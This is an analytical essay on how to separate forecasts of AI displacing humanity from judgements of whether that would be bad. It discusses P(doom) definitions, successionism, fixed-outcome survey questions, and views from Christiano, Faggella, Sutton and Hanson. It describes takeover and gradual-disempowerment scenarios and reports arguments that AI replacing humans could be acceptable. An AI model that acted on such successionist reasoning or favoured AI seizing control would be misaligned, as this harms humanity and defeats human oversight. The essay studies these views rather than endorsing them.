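# Conditional questions that separate forecasts of AI displacing humans from judgements of whether that would be bad

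## What separates a forecast of AI displacement from a judgement of it

Arguments about advanced AI often concern the possibility that AI systems will take over from humans. How likely a takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions, but in conversation people tend to answer both at once, with a word such as "worried" or a single percentage. A listener then cannot tell which question the answer reflects.

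Suppose Anna and Ben both say they are not worried about an AI takeover. Anna thinks it will not happen, while Ben thinks it may well happen and would not much mind. They would give a pollster the same answer and might vote the same way on a bill to regulate AI companies, but hardly any argument would persuade both of them. Evidence that AI systems had begun to seek power would weaken Anna's position but not Ben's. A vivid account of what people would lose under AI rule would move Ben, while Anna would agree with it and still not worry. Their answers would differ if the pollster asked them to suppose that AI systems already ran the world and to say how bad that would be.

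### The outcomes and the attitudes

A forecast is the probability a person gives to an outcome, and a valuation is their judgement of how good or bad the outcome would be if it happened. Anna and Ben differ in both.

"Takeover" can refer to several outcomes. Human extinction is the death of every human. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with humans still alive. Displacement is a broader category in which AI systems replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, whether or not humans survive. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to which outcome has occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could bring down civilisation, treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and gives gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe its own probability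 branch.

Disempowerment can also come without displacement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that humans can lose it through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The paper also describes three mechanisms of disempowerment from a 2024 paper by Bales: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over humans; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in settling humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to displacement, and it doesn't require anyone to be poor or in pain. That is partly why people can agree that it is coming and still disagree about whether it would be bad.

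Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, at least if the successors are worthy. This is a value judgement, and a successionist may think the replacement likely or unlikely. Journalists and critics use this recent term more readily than some of the people they apply it to. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) used it for those who attended a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and not everyone there accepted the label. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, reserves the word for the belief that AI systems should take over and kill humans or override their interests. He finds a different position plausible, which he calls "handoverism". It holds that humans should put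 their own interests first, and that aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests well. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out people who would replace humans with enhanced or digitised descendants.

Public statements about the end of human control are often forecasts that sound like judgements of whether it would be good. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry holds a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he attributed the consensus to a shared intuition that the change is inevitable, and denied that people agree it is good. The text of the lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*,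 leaves open whether displacement would be good for humans. They might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, or they might become less and less able to affect anything. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the same company, wrote the next month in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that humanity's control over its own future should be preserved. That is a judgement, and it doesn't depend on how likely they think the loss of control is.

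An argument can slide from forecast to valuation without anyone noticing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on how ideologies that favour replacing humans with AI spread, predicts that they will present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Only "inevitable" is a forecast. Someone who accepts it may also accept "desirable" because that makes the prospect easier to live with, but being inevitable doesn't make replacement good or bad. *Why I am not a successionist* keeps the forecast and the valuation separate. It treats as understandable a person who thinks humanity's end is certain and takes some solace in the survival of AI beings, but objects to those who ask people to be happy with that end and choose it.

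### Probability times badness

The standard way to combine a forecast with a valuation is to multiply them. List the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen, give each a probability *p* and a badness *b*, and add up the products:

expected badness = *p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + *p*₃*b*₃ + …

People's ratings of how bad an outcome would be can be compared only if they use a scale with the same fixed points. Here, 0 is a world that humans go on running much as they do now, and 100 is extinction with nothing of value afterwards. Outcomes better than the present get negative numbers.

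Anna gives displacement a probability of 5% and a badness of 100, because she expects it to mean extinction. Her expected badness is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Ben gives it a probability of 50% and a badness of 10, so his expected badness is also 5. A law that halved the probability of displacement would reduce expected badness by 2.5 for each of them, so they should be willing to give up the same amount for it.

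Anna and Ben would value other measures differently. Suppose a treaty could secure property and self-government for humans living under AI rule, and so take 5 points off the badness of displacement. It would lower Ben's expected badness by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points and Anna's by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If news instead convinced both of them that displacement was certain, Ben's expected badness would rise to 10, the most it can be on his present values, and Anna's would rise to 100.

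Carla and Dev both put the probability of displacement at 60%. On average, Carla rates its badness at 80, while Dev, a successionist, rates it at −20. A government proposes a pause in AI development that would cut the probability to 30% but forgo benefits worth 5 points. For Carla, expected badness falls from 48 to 24 + 5 = 29, so she supports the pause. For Dev, it rises from −12 to −6 + 5 = −1, so he opposes it. Better forecasting would not resolve their dispute, because they already agree about what is likely to happen.

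Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a risk by its probability, scope and severity. Scope and severity together determine how bad the loss would be. Bostrom adds that what people should regard as a risk "depends on an evaluation", because a risk is by definition a prospect that somebody rates negatively. He conservatively estimates that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future human lives. Cutting the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation, so anyone who accepts this valuation has reason to act on even a very small probability.

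He also gives a lower bound of 10⁵² lives of ordinary length for a future in which minds run mainly on computers. Someone who counts those lives places nearly all of the future's value in non-biological minds, so they cannot object to AI displacement merely because the successors would be machines. They would have to object on the basis of which machines succeed us and what those machines' lives would be like.

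People can think displacement likely or unlikely, and bad or not bad, which gives four positions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an AI company employee who thinks permanent disempowerment is likely and bad. He told her it is "not my preferred outcome", but he sees no other way for things to go. *Why I am not a successionist* holds that the end of humanity would be bad and that the risk of it from AI is low. Ben's position is close to likely and not bad, as is that of effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible. Vox describes its founder, Guillaume Verdon, as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and no special loyalty to biological life. People who think displacement unlikely and not bad attract the least notice, but they may work hardest to bring it about, because people tend to campaign for events they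 would welcome but don't expect to happen otherwise.

Someone who is "not worried" could hold any of three of the four positions. The grid also doesn't record how bad someone thinks an outcome would be. Teslo's source said that rule by an AI would still be much better than what he feared most, everyone dying, so recording his view only as "bad" would leave out the larger part of it.

### When the definition contains the verdict

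The arithmetic works only if the probability and the badness are separate numbers. The most common number in this debate, P(doom), often mixes the two. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and people often give theirs without saying which outcomes count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives two well-known examples. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It is unclear from either phrase whether a comfortable life under AI rule would count as a catastrophe.

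More formal definitions of existential risk can also require a value judgement. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. A forecaster must decide which futures are desirable before giving a probability for such an event.

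Bostrom's definition relies on a value judgement in a second place, the word "humanity". He uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees nothing to suggest that the biological species tracks what people have reason to value. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre that hosted his work, accordingly says that humans replacing themselves with intelligent machines "would not necessarily" be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the machines' quality of life were far lower than ours. *Are existential risks just about humanity* likewise takes the potential at stake to be that of humanity or its "descendants". Bostrom says an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and he counts every premature extinction as one, even where some theories of value would find it fairly benign. But worthy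 machines might count as humanity continuing, so that rule does not settle the case Carla and Dev disagree about.

A definition of existential risk that includes a value judgement works for deciding what a society should prevent, but a probability based on it is not a pure forecast. Other writers have chosen narrower terms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats only humanity as being at stake, for convenience and to follow common usage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts permanent disempowerment as an existential risk even if the disempowered are content. A technical report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) suggests that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. That term is easier to apply, but it leaves out every future in which humans survive without power.

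The Forecasting Research Institute used numerical thresholds to define existential catastrophe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project that brought together people with opposed views of the danger. Its researchers first wanted a definition close to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for judging later whether a dystopia had become permanent or humanity's potential had been lost. They instead counted extinction, a world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or a human population below one million, with the latter two beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. The choice of thresholds reflects a judgement about what matters, but a respondent can apply them without sharing that judgement.

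Suppose Carla and Dev agree on how their 60% divides up. They give 35% to a future in which AI systems run everything and billions of humans live on in comfort with no say, 15% to one in which humans die out and a flourishing AI civilisation follows, and 10% to one in which humans die out and nothing of value follows. Humans stay in charge in the remaining 40%. Carla thinks any future without human control throws away humanity's potential. Dev, a successionist, thinks a flourishing AI civilisation fulfils that potential, whether or not humans survive.

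| What counts as doom | Carla's P(doom) | Dev's P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of humanity's potential | 60% | 10% |
| Population or economy below the threshold | 25% | 25% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 60% | 60% |

Dev and Carla agree about the technology, although the first line makes Dev look like a sceptic about AI takeover. They could even fear opposite outcomes. Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* treat a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as a catastrophe. If Dev believes that half of the 40% consists of worlds that give up advanced AI for good, his P(doom) rises to 30%, and two thirds of it comes from worlds that Carla would be glad to live in.

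The numerical definition removes this distortion, but it excludes an AI takeover that leaves ten million humans alive in a booming economy, which many people would call the central case. Its advantage is that it makes disagreement between forecasters easier to interpret. The project recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" in April and May 2023. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The definition does not depend on whether the successors would be worthy, so a gap of that size is hard to attribute to differing values, provided that participants applied it as written. The estimates still depended on the exact outcome specified. When asked separately for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median answer of 32% and the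 sceptics gave 1%.

### Two kinds of "if"

Forecasts and valuations can both be conditional, and they sound alike in everyday speech. "If AI outperforms people at every task, how likely is it that humans lose control for good?" calls for a conditional forecast. "If humans lose control for good, how bad would that be?" calls for a conditional valuation. We can use events to check how well calibrated a forecast is. Events can also change a person's valuation, but we can't use them to score it.

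A conditional forecast also differs from a plain one, and people who quote figures often drop the condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if someone develops AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. A respondent who answers 20%, and who thinks such AI only 50% likely ever to exist, puts the unconditional probability at 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, plus whatever risk comes from weaker systems. The condition specifies only the technology, so respondents still have to judge what counts as "extremely bad", for which the survey gave human extinction as an example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports other questions that name extinction or similarly severe disempowerment instead.

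Two techniques aim to separate the forecast from the judgement. A fixed-outcome question stipulates the outcome and asks only whether it would be good or bad. Alexander does this when he describes a perfectly aligned AI candidate for president and asks whether the reader would vote for it. A survey can ask the same respondents about likelihood and badness separately, which avoids a double-barrelled question that takes one answer for both.

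## The case that a fixed-outcome question exposes hidden values

The case for fixed-outcome questions starts from the fact that the same evidence can raise one person's expected badness and lower another's. Suppose a run of alarming experiments raises Anna's, Ben's and Dev's probability of displacement from 5% to 60%. Expected badness rises by 55 points for Anna, who rates displacement at 100, and by 5.5 for Ben, who rates it at 10. It falls by 11 for Dev, who rates it at −20, so the same results would make Dev feel better about the future.

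Dev doesn't think an AI takeover would be bad, so showing him that one is likely can't persuade him to support a pause. He may never mention this. He can criticise the experiments or point to failed forecasts, and his opponents can spend years replying. Asking him "suppose it happened, would it be bad?" takes a minute, and both sides learn from his answer whether more evidence about probability could change his mind about a pause.

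People who would accept AI displacing humans have a reason to keep the conversation on probabilities. They can safely tell a colleague or a legislator that it is very unlikely, but not that they wouldn't mind it. Vox's reporter could attend the "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York only by agreeing to name nobody except the keynote speakers, because the participants know that their view is taboo. Keeping to probabilities doesn't require lying. A person can sincerely think the risk is small and also not care much about it, and will naturally give the first reason because it is easier to defend.

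### Who has said they would accept it

The closest thing to a count is an estimate by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

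Critch's testimony is first-hand, but it is one man's impression. His colleagues are not a random sample of AI developers, and his conversations were not a survey with fixed wording. If he spoke to 300 people, 1% would be three of them and 10% would be thirty. Because he thinks about extinction for a living, some may have been more open with him and others more guarded. People also say things like "Humanity doesn't deserve to survive" in a gloomy mood, without wanting anyone to act on it. His figure counts only those who foresee extinction within our lifetimes and accept it, so it leaves out anyone who would accept AI rule so long as humans lived on under it.

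Critch thinks these people matter to the forecast as well. He puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction by about 2050 at 85%. Of that, 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level intelligence. The other 50 come from a slower process in which AI-run industries stop needing humans, first as workers and then as customers. He expects 1% to 10% of humanity to go along with this willingly and to gain power from it until they die too. Teaching AI systems to obey would not prevent it, because the person they obey may not care whether humanity survives. If he is right, a forecaster has to know what powerful people value before estimating what will happen.

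A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so humanity lacks agreement that it is heading toward extinction and on what to do. That is a good reason to keep arguing about probabilities with most voters and politicians, but a weaker reason to do so with the few people who decide what AI companies build.

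The phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" describes a similar group. It comes from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, which Landymore summarised for the technology site Futurism in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Price had thought of AI researchers as either optimists about controlling the technology or "doomers" who wanted a time-out. He then came across a third type, who asked what the big deal was. His most distinguished example is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward) and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton told him that human biology isn't sacred and that most species go extinct. If humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", Sutton thought their end would be OK.

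According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton asked the audience of a 2015 talk to suppose that AI killed everyone, and then asked whether that would be so bad. This is a fixed-outcome question, and he hoped the answer would be "no". In 2023 he made both a forecast, that AI "could displace us from existence", and a judgement, that "we should not resist succession".

The evidence about other people is thinner. Price's account of Google co-founder Larry Page relies on the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of a 2015 birthday party, where Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that many AI researchers think a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. He added that few people believe this, but they hold very influential positions. Lanier was describing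 other people's opinions and gave no number. Landymore's headline also goes further than Sutton did, since Sutton spoke openly, attached a condition and called the outcome acceptable without saying he hoped for it.

At drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it was fine if humans didn't survive. He said that because companies had trained AI on human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on, and he was okay with that "on the cosmic level". He is one unnamed man at an event for people sympathetic to that view. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total wellbeing in them, or lean heavily that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Even if the commentary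 is right about how many there are, a utilitarian who doubts that machines can feel anything has no reason to accept extinction for their sake.

These sources show that some people in AI, at least one of them eminent, would accept human extinction, but they don't show how many. Sutton, the clearest case, has never hidden his view. The belief that many others are hiding theirs rests mostly on Critch's conversations and Lanier's impressions, so the best argument for a fixed-outcome question is that someone could put it to a few hundred AI developers in the same words and find out how many would accept extinction.

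### Building the question

The first step is to stipulate the outcome as something that has already happened: "It is the year 2150. The last humans died some time ago, and AI systems run everything that people used to run." The description should contain only facts that respondents can accept whatever their values. In an Effective Altruism forum debate recorded in *Discussion Thread*, one participant objected to a definition of extinction that depended on what was morally valuable. The participant said that people who don't believe in objective moral truths might never agree on which worlds counted, and that a small amount of moral value in one part of an AI system might seem to turn an extinction into a non-extinction. "The last humans died" avoids this problem because, unlike "Humanity lost its potential", it doesn't depend on a view of what is valuable.

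The second step is to remove probability from the question. The questioner says that it doesn't matter how likely the outcome is or whether anyone could have prevented it. The question has to avoid words such as "risk" and "might", and also "should", because what people should do depends on the costs, the alternatives and the odds. The questioner also has to name a comparison, such as a world that humans go on running much as they do now. Otherwise, a respondent who expects a nuclear war might call AI succession good because the only alternative they can imagine is worse.

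The third step is to change one feature of the outcome, keep every other word the same and ask again. If the answer changes, the respondent cares about that feature. For example, an interviewer could ask the Vox reporter's companion whether he would still be okay with human extinction if the surviving AI had learned nothing from human writing. A "no" would mean that he cares about some human inheritance and would not accept just any successor.

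### Four versions of one outcome

Four versions of the same future are enough to separate the commonest objections:

1. *Bare*: humans die out, and AI systems remain.
2. *Chosen*: the same, but everyone freely decides to have no more children, and nobody suffers.
3. *Flourishing*: the same as the chosen version, and the AI systems are conscious and live well.
4. *Unfeeling*: the same as the chosen version, but the AI systems feel nothing.

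The table gives invented ratings for Carla, Dev and a third person, Farah. The scale is the same as before, except that 100 now stands for an extinction that nobody chose.

| Version | Carla | Farah | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Chosen | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Flourishing | 90 | 10 | −60 |
| Unfeeling | 90 | 10 | 90 |

If a question specifies only that AI displaces humans, calling that outcome bad reveals little about a person's values. Almost everybody would, and because it may involve billions of violent deaths, people can object to it without having any view about the species. Calling it acceptable reveals much more, because the questioner has promised nothing good about the successors.

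Farah's rating drops by 90 points once people choose their own end. She objects to how humans die out and hardly at all to there being no humans afterwards. Carla's rating drops by only 10, so she values the survival of the species, and a universal free choice doesn't make up for losing it. Farah's answer has something in common with *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long-term future has no inherent preference for a human future over an AI one, but that extinction would still be a disaster for the people alive at the time. Someone who thinks this way should mind extinction much less if it cuts nobody's life short.

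The step from bare to chosen breaks the rule about changing one feature at a time, because it both removes suffering and adds consent. A careful questioner would add a version between them, in which something in the water supply painlessly ends human fertility without anyone's consent. If Farah rates that version at 95, she cares about consent, but if she rates it at 15, she was thinking of the suffering and the early deaths.

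The flourishing and unfeeling versions differ only in whether the successors have good experiences, so a changed answer between them shows that a person cares about welfare regardless of who or what has it. Dev's rating changes by 150 points. He would side with Carla against machines that feel nothing, and they could campaign together for a ban on handing the world to any system that people had no good reason to think conscious. Carla rates both versions the same, so no discovery about machine consciousness will change her mind.

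People who welcome AI successors might disagree about ones that feel nothing. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, told his audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying it, so he ought to hate a future of unfeeling successors. The man who took comfort in AI's training on human text gave a reason that doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything. Sutton's remarks to Price are about whether humans are the most interesting part of the universe, and since a machine might be very interesting and feel nothing, they don't show how he would answer.

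Dev's rating of 0 for the chosen version looks like indifference, but it comes from two strong opinions that cancel out. His earlier probabilities for extinction, 15% with flourishing successors and 10% without, make flourishing successors 60% likely once humans have died out. The chosen version doesn't specify what the successors are like, so he averages over the possibilities:

0.6 × (−60) + 0.4 × 90 = 0

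If a theory of consciousness persuaded him that the successors would almost certainly feel, and his 60% became 90%, his rating would fall to −45 although his values had stayed the same. The question removed the probability of extinction, and a different probability came in through a detail that the question left open. With all three ratings a questioner can recover it. If *c*, *f* and *u* are a person's ratings of the chosen, flourishing and unfeeling versions, the probability they give to flourishing successors is

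*q* = (*u* − *c*) / (*u* − *f*)

which for Dev is 90/150, or 0.6. This works only for someone who answers consistently and considers no third kind of successor. Critics of the method doubt that any list of versions could describe an outcome fully enough, but the flourishing and unfeeling versions at least close the gap that matters most to Dev.

### De Garis's audience votes

Hugo de Garis was asking audiences a question of this general kind by 2008, when he ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. He expected engineers to build "artilects", short for artificial intellects, with minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human's. Humanity would divide over them, he predicted, into "Cosmists" who wanted to build them and "Terrans" who wanted to stop the Cosmists, and the two would fight a war that killed billions. (A third camp, the "Cyborgs", would try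 to become artilects themselves.)

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis wrote that he usually ended his talks with a yes-or-no vote. He asked whether people personally felt that humanity should build these "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite "the risk that they might decide", once highly advanced, to exterminate it. The audience usually split about evenly, and otherwise about 60 to 40 one way or the other. He did not publish the number of talks, the audience sizes or the vote counts. The voters had also chosen to hear him speak and had just listened to him describe the war.

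The question specifies that there is a risk but leaves voters to estimate its size, so it doesn't fix the outcome. Anna put the risk at 5% and Ben at 50%, and their expected losses both came to 5 points. Suppose both think artilects would bring benefits worth 8 points if things went well. Anna's expected gain is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, which is more than her expected loss, so she votes yes. Ben's is only 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than his, so he votes no, although he is the one who wouldn't much mind being replaced. De Garis would have counted Anna as a Cosmist and Ben as a Terran.

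Asking whether humanity "should build" artilects also mixes judgements of the outcome with other considerations. De Garis lists six arguments for Cosmism. Three are reasons to want artilects: building them would give humanity a part in the larger cosmos, satisfy a religious impulse and amount to building gods. The other three are that human curiosity, the money in it and military rivalry make the project impossible to stop. Someone persuaded only by those last three might vote yes out of resignation and still think the result terrible. Terrans, meanwhile, object that Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. That objection is about consent and has little bearing on whether a world of artilects would be worse than a human one.

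De Garis thought the even split would make the coming war more bitter. He also noticed that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, awed by what artilects could become and horrified at the prospect of the war. An audience of ambivalent people who must vote yes or no can divide evenly without containing two hostile camps. His votes are therefore weak evidence that half of any audience would accept replacement, but reasonable evidence that many of his listeners would take some risk of extinction for a very large prize. To ask the fixed-outcome question, he would have needed to stipulate that humanity had built the artilects and been wiped out by them, then ask whether this was a bad outcome.

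### Direction without weight

Some people will avoid even the corrected question, as the investor Peter Thiel seemed to when he hesitated over whether he wanted the human race to endure. Even a prompt, sincere answer of "good" or "bad" gives only the direction of a person's valuation, not its size. Carla and Farah would both call the chosen version bad. Suppose an AI programme would raise the probability of that outcome by two percentage points and bring medical benefits worth one point on the same scale. Carla's expected loss is 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 points, so she opposes the programme. Farah's is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, so she supports it. A pollster who had recorded only "bad" for both would have expected them to vote the same way.

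Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 helps only if the respondent also rates the medical benefits and whatever else is at stake, such as wealth, years of delay or the safety of people alive today, on the same scale. Critch described his colleagues as okay with causing extinction "in the service of other goals", and a person can feel that way while sincerely believing that extinction would be bad. Such a person would give the same answer as Carla to every version in the table, so a questioner would have to ask what each of them would give up to prevent the outcome to tell them apart.

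## The case that no single question can capture the valuation

Some people who have thought hard about AI successors would not say whether replacement would be bad without knowing what the successors were like, how they had come to power and what would have happened otherwise. To them, the question is like asking whether it would be bad to emigrate. Almost everyone would need to know the country and the reason for leaving before they could answer.

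### Christiano's gamble

Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

Let extinction be worth 0 and a future with aligned AI be worth 1. The gamble is then worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. Christiano rates unaligned AI in general far lower. He guesses that what such systems did for their own ends would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he says more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. At 0.25, he should hand the world to an unaligned AI he knew nothing about only if the alternative carried more than a 75% chance of extinction. The same takeover would therefore be bad if the alternative carried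 a 10% risk of extinction and good if it carried a 90% risk.

Setting extinction at zero is a choice. One critic of Christiano's argument said that if valuable alien life could exist in the parts of the universe an AI might reach, a valueless AI that expanded would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. Another warned that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker systems able to feel pain. If either is right, some successors are worth less than zero, and no risk of extinction would be high enough to justify handing control to them.

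Christiano rejects the common intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they do. He thinks it comes from comparing AI systems to children, when corporations are just as good a comparison, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether it would do anything worthwhile with the galaxies, which compassionate people may confuse. He worries that companies will make AI systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who then objects to handing over the universe will look like a moral monster.

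Christiano believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his example depends on where they came from. Humans could simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation appeared, test whether its members would hand their own world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, and give them control if they passed. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another's, which he thinks is better than every civilisation running a 10% risk of extinction. He calls the plan completely insane as a way to build AI, but uses it to argue that beings produced by much the same process as humans have a claim on our goodwill, as people from another star would. He doubts that small differences in the process matter, such as simulated planets being 10% smaller than real ones. On his view, then, whether successors would be good depends on only a few of their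 features.

He would still prefer aligned AI to a successor that was probably good, because people with aligned AI could think for longer and hand over later if they chose. If an interviewer asked him about the outcome and then about the decision, he could consistently answer "that might be fine" and "don't do it".

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the PepsiCo comparison. An AI with an odd goal could still be conscious and take satisfaction in reaching it, as people do when they buy luxury watches. AI systems that learn mostly from human writing would probably also acquire human-like preferences. The post then judges unaligned AI from three moral positions. For a total utilitarian, preventing unaligned AI may be worth roughly nothing, since the alternative to a human civilisation would be an AI civilisation rather than an empty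 universe. Someone who values the human species for itself would find its loss terrible, and would delay a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Someone who cares about people alive now would mind their deaths, but the post argues that these would not be far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over the coming decades.

If three people hold the three positions, they disagree about values, which is what a fixed-outcome question is meant to detect, so their different verdicts don't show that the question has no answer. It is harder to answer for a single person drawn to more than one position. The post's writer finds the utilitarian position and the concern for people now alive the most compelling, and learning more about the successors wouldn't settle how much weight he should give each.

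### Faggella's matrix

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, wants humanity to create a worthy successor. The notes to *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his interview series The Trajectory, describe such beings as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he says that rushing to build the first thing that resembles strong AI would not reliably produce a worthy successor, and that avoiding a reckless arms race will take coordination. He would therefore call many AI takeovers bad. Some of his guests also give conditional answers. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British astrophysicist, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

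Faggella places people on a grid called the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, according to the London Futurists podcast, which interviewed him about it. The columns give the future a person hopes for. "Preservation" means creating nothing that goes much beyond present humans, "progression" allows enhanced people and strong AI that serves mainly as a tool, and "ascension" welcomes minds as far beyond humans as humans are beyond their earliest ancestors. The rows give the means: strict national and international control, collaboration through treaties and international bodies, or openness with no regulation. Faggella told Koetsier where he would put himself and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy.

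| | Preservation | Progression | Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Yampolskiy, near the border with progression | | |
| **Collaboration** | | Bengio | Faggella |
| **Openness** | | | |

The columns come close to a valuation, but the rows also depend on forecasts. Koetsier said he understood the wish for preservation under strict control but saw no hope of controlling the technology. That prediction alone could move a person down the grid. Faggella wants ascension but thinks it may make sense to stay in Bengio's square for a while, because he fears what a race would produce. He describes Bengio as open to an eventual ascension if it comes gradually. The two men are in different columns, but their disagreement is partly, perhaps mainly, about pace.

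A person's column also shows only which future they like best. Of two people in the progression column, one might rate ascension as slightly worse than their favourite and the other as the end of everything worth having. Faggella treats the grid as a "tool for discourse" and asks people what has led them to their square. A listener learns more from the answers than from the square. Yampolskiy's reason, in Faggella's account, is that value in posthuman minds doesn't count, however rich their experience. The grid has no square for that opinion, which would determine how he answered a fixed-outcome question.

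David Shapiro, a writer on AI who once believed that humanity was a stepping stone to machine life, objects to the idea of a duty to step aside. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he says that such a duty requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who has the authority to decide that. The argument Faggella gave Koetsier doesn't depend on those claims. He says that humans experience more richness than amino acids do and that later minds could experience more than humans, which a person can believe without despising humans. Shapiro's question about authority is harder to answer when it concerns the word "worthy". Asking whether it would be bad for a worthy successor to replace us tells us little, because people will call a successor worthy if they would be willing to let it replace them. A useful question has to describe the successor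 without using that word.

### Hanson's change of cause

The economist Robin Hanson reverses the technique by keeping the outcome fixed and changing its cause. He imagines that nobody ever builds advanced AI, but that over many centuries our human descendants change until their values are as far from ours as an AI's might be. Would that be as bad as AI systems with those values taking over?

Hanson sees little reason to treat the two cases differently. He argues that we don't think our distant ancestors' values were much better than ours, so we have no good reason to think ours are much better than those of our descendants, among whom he counts AI systems. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so strange values are not a drawback unique to handing decisions to AI. It adds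 that the future is likely to fall well short of its potential by default, and that handing over decisions would only have to lead to something better than that default.

A person can consistently call both cases bad. One of Hanson's readers imagined telling a conservative relative that his children would all convert to another religion and live happily, and reported that the relative seemed horrified by the idea. Anyone who feels this way about AI also has reason to worry about ordinary cultural change, and may want considerable control over future generations. A person who calls both cases acceptable can still fear a violent transition to AI, but can no longer object that the successors would not share our values.

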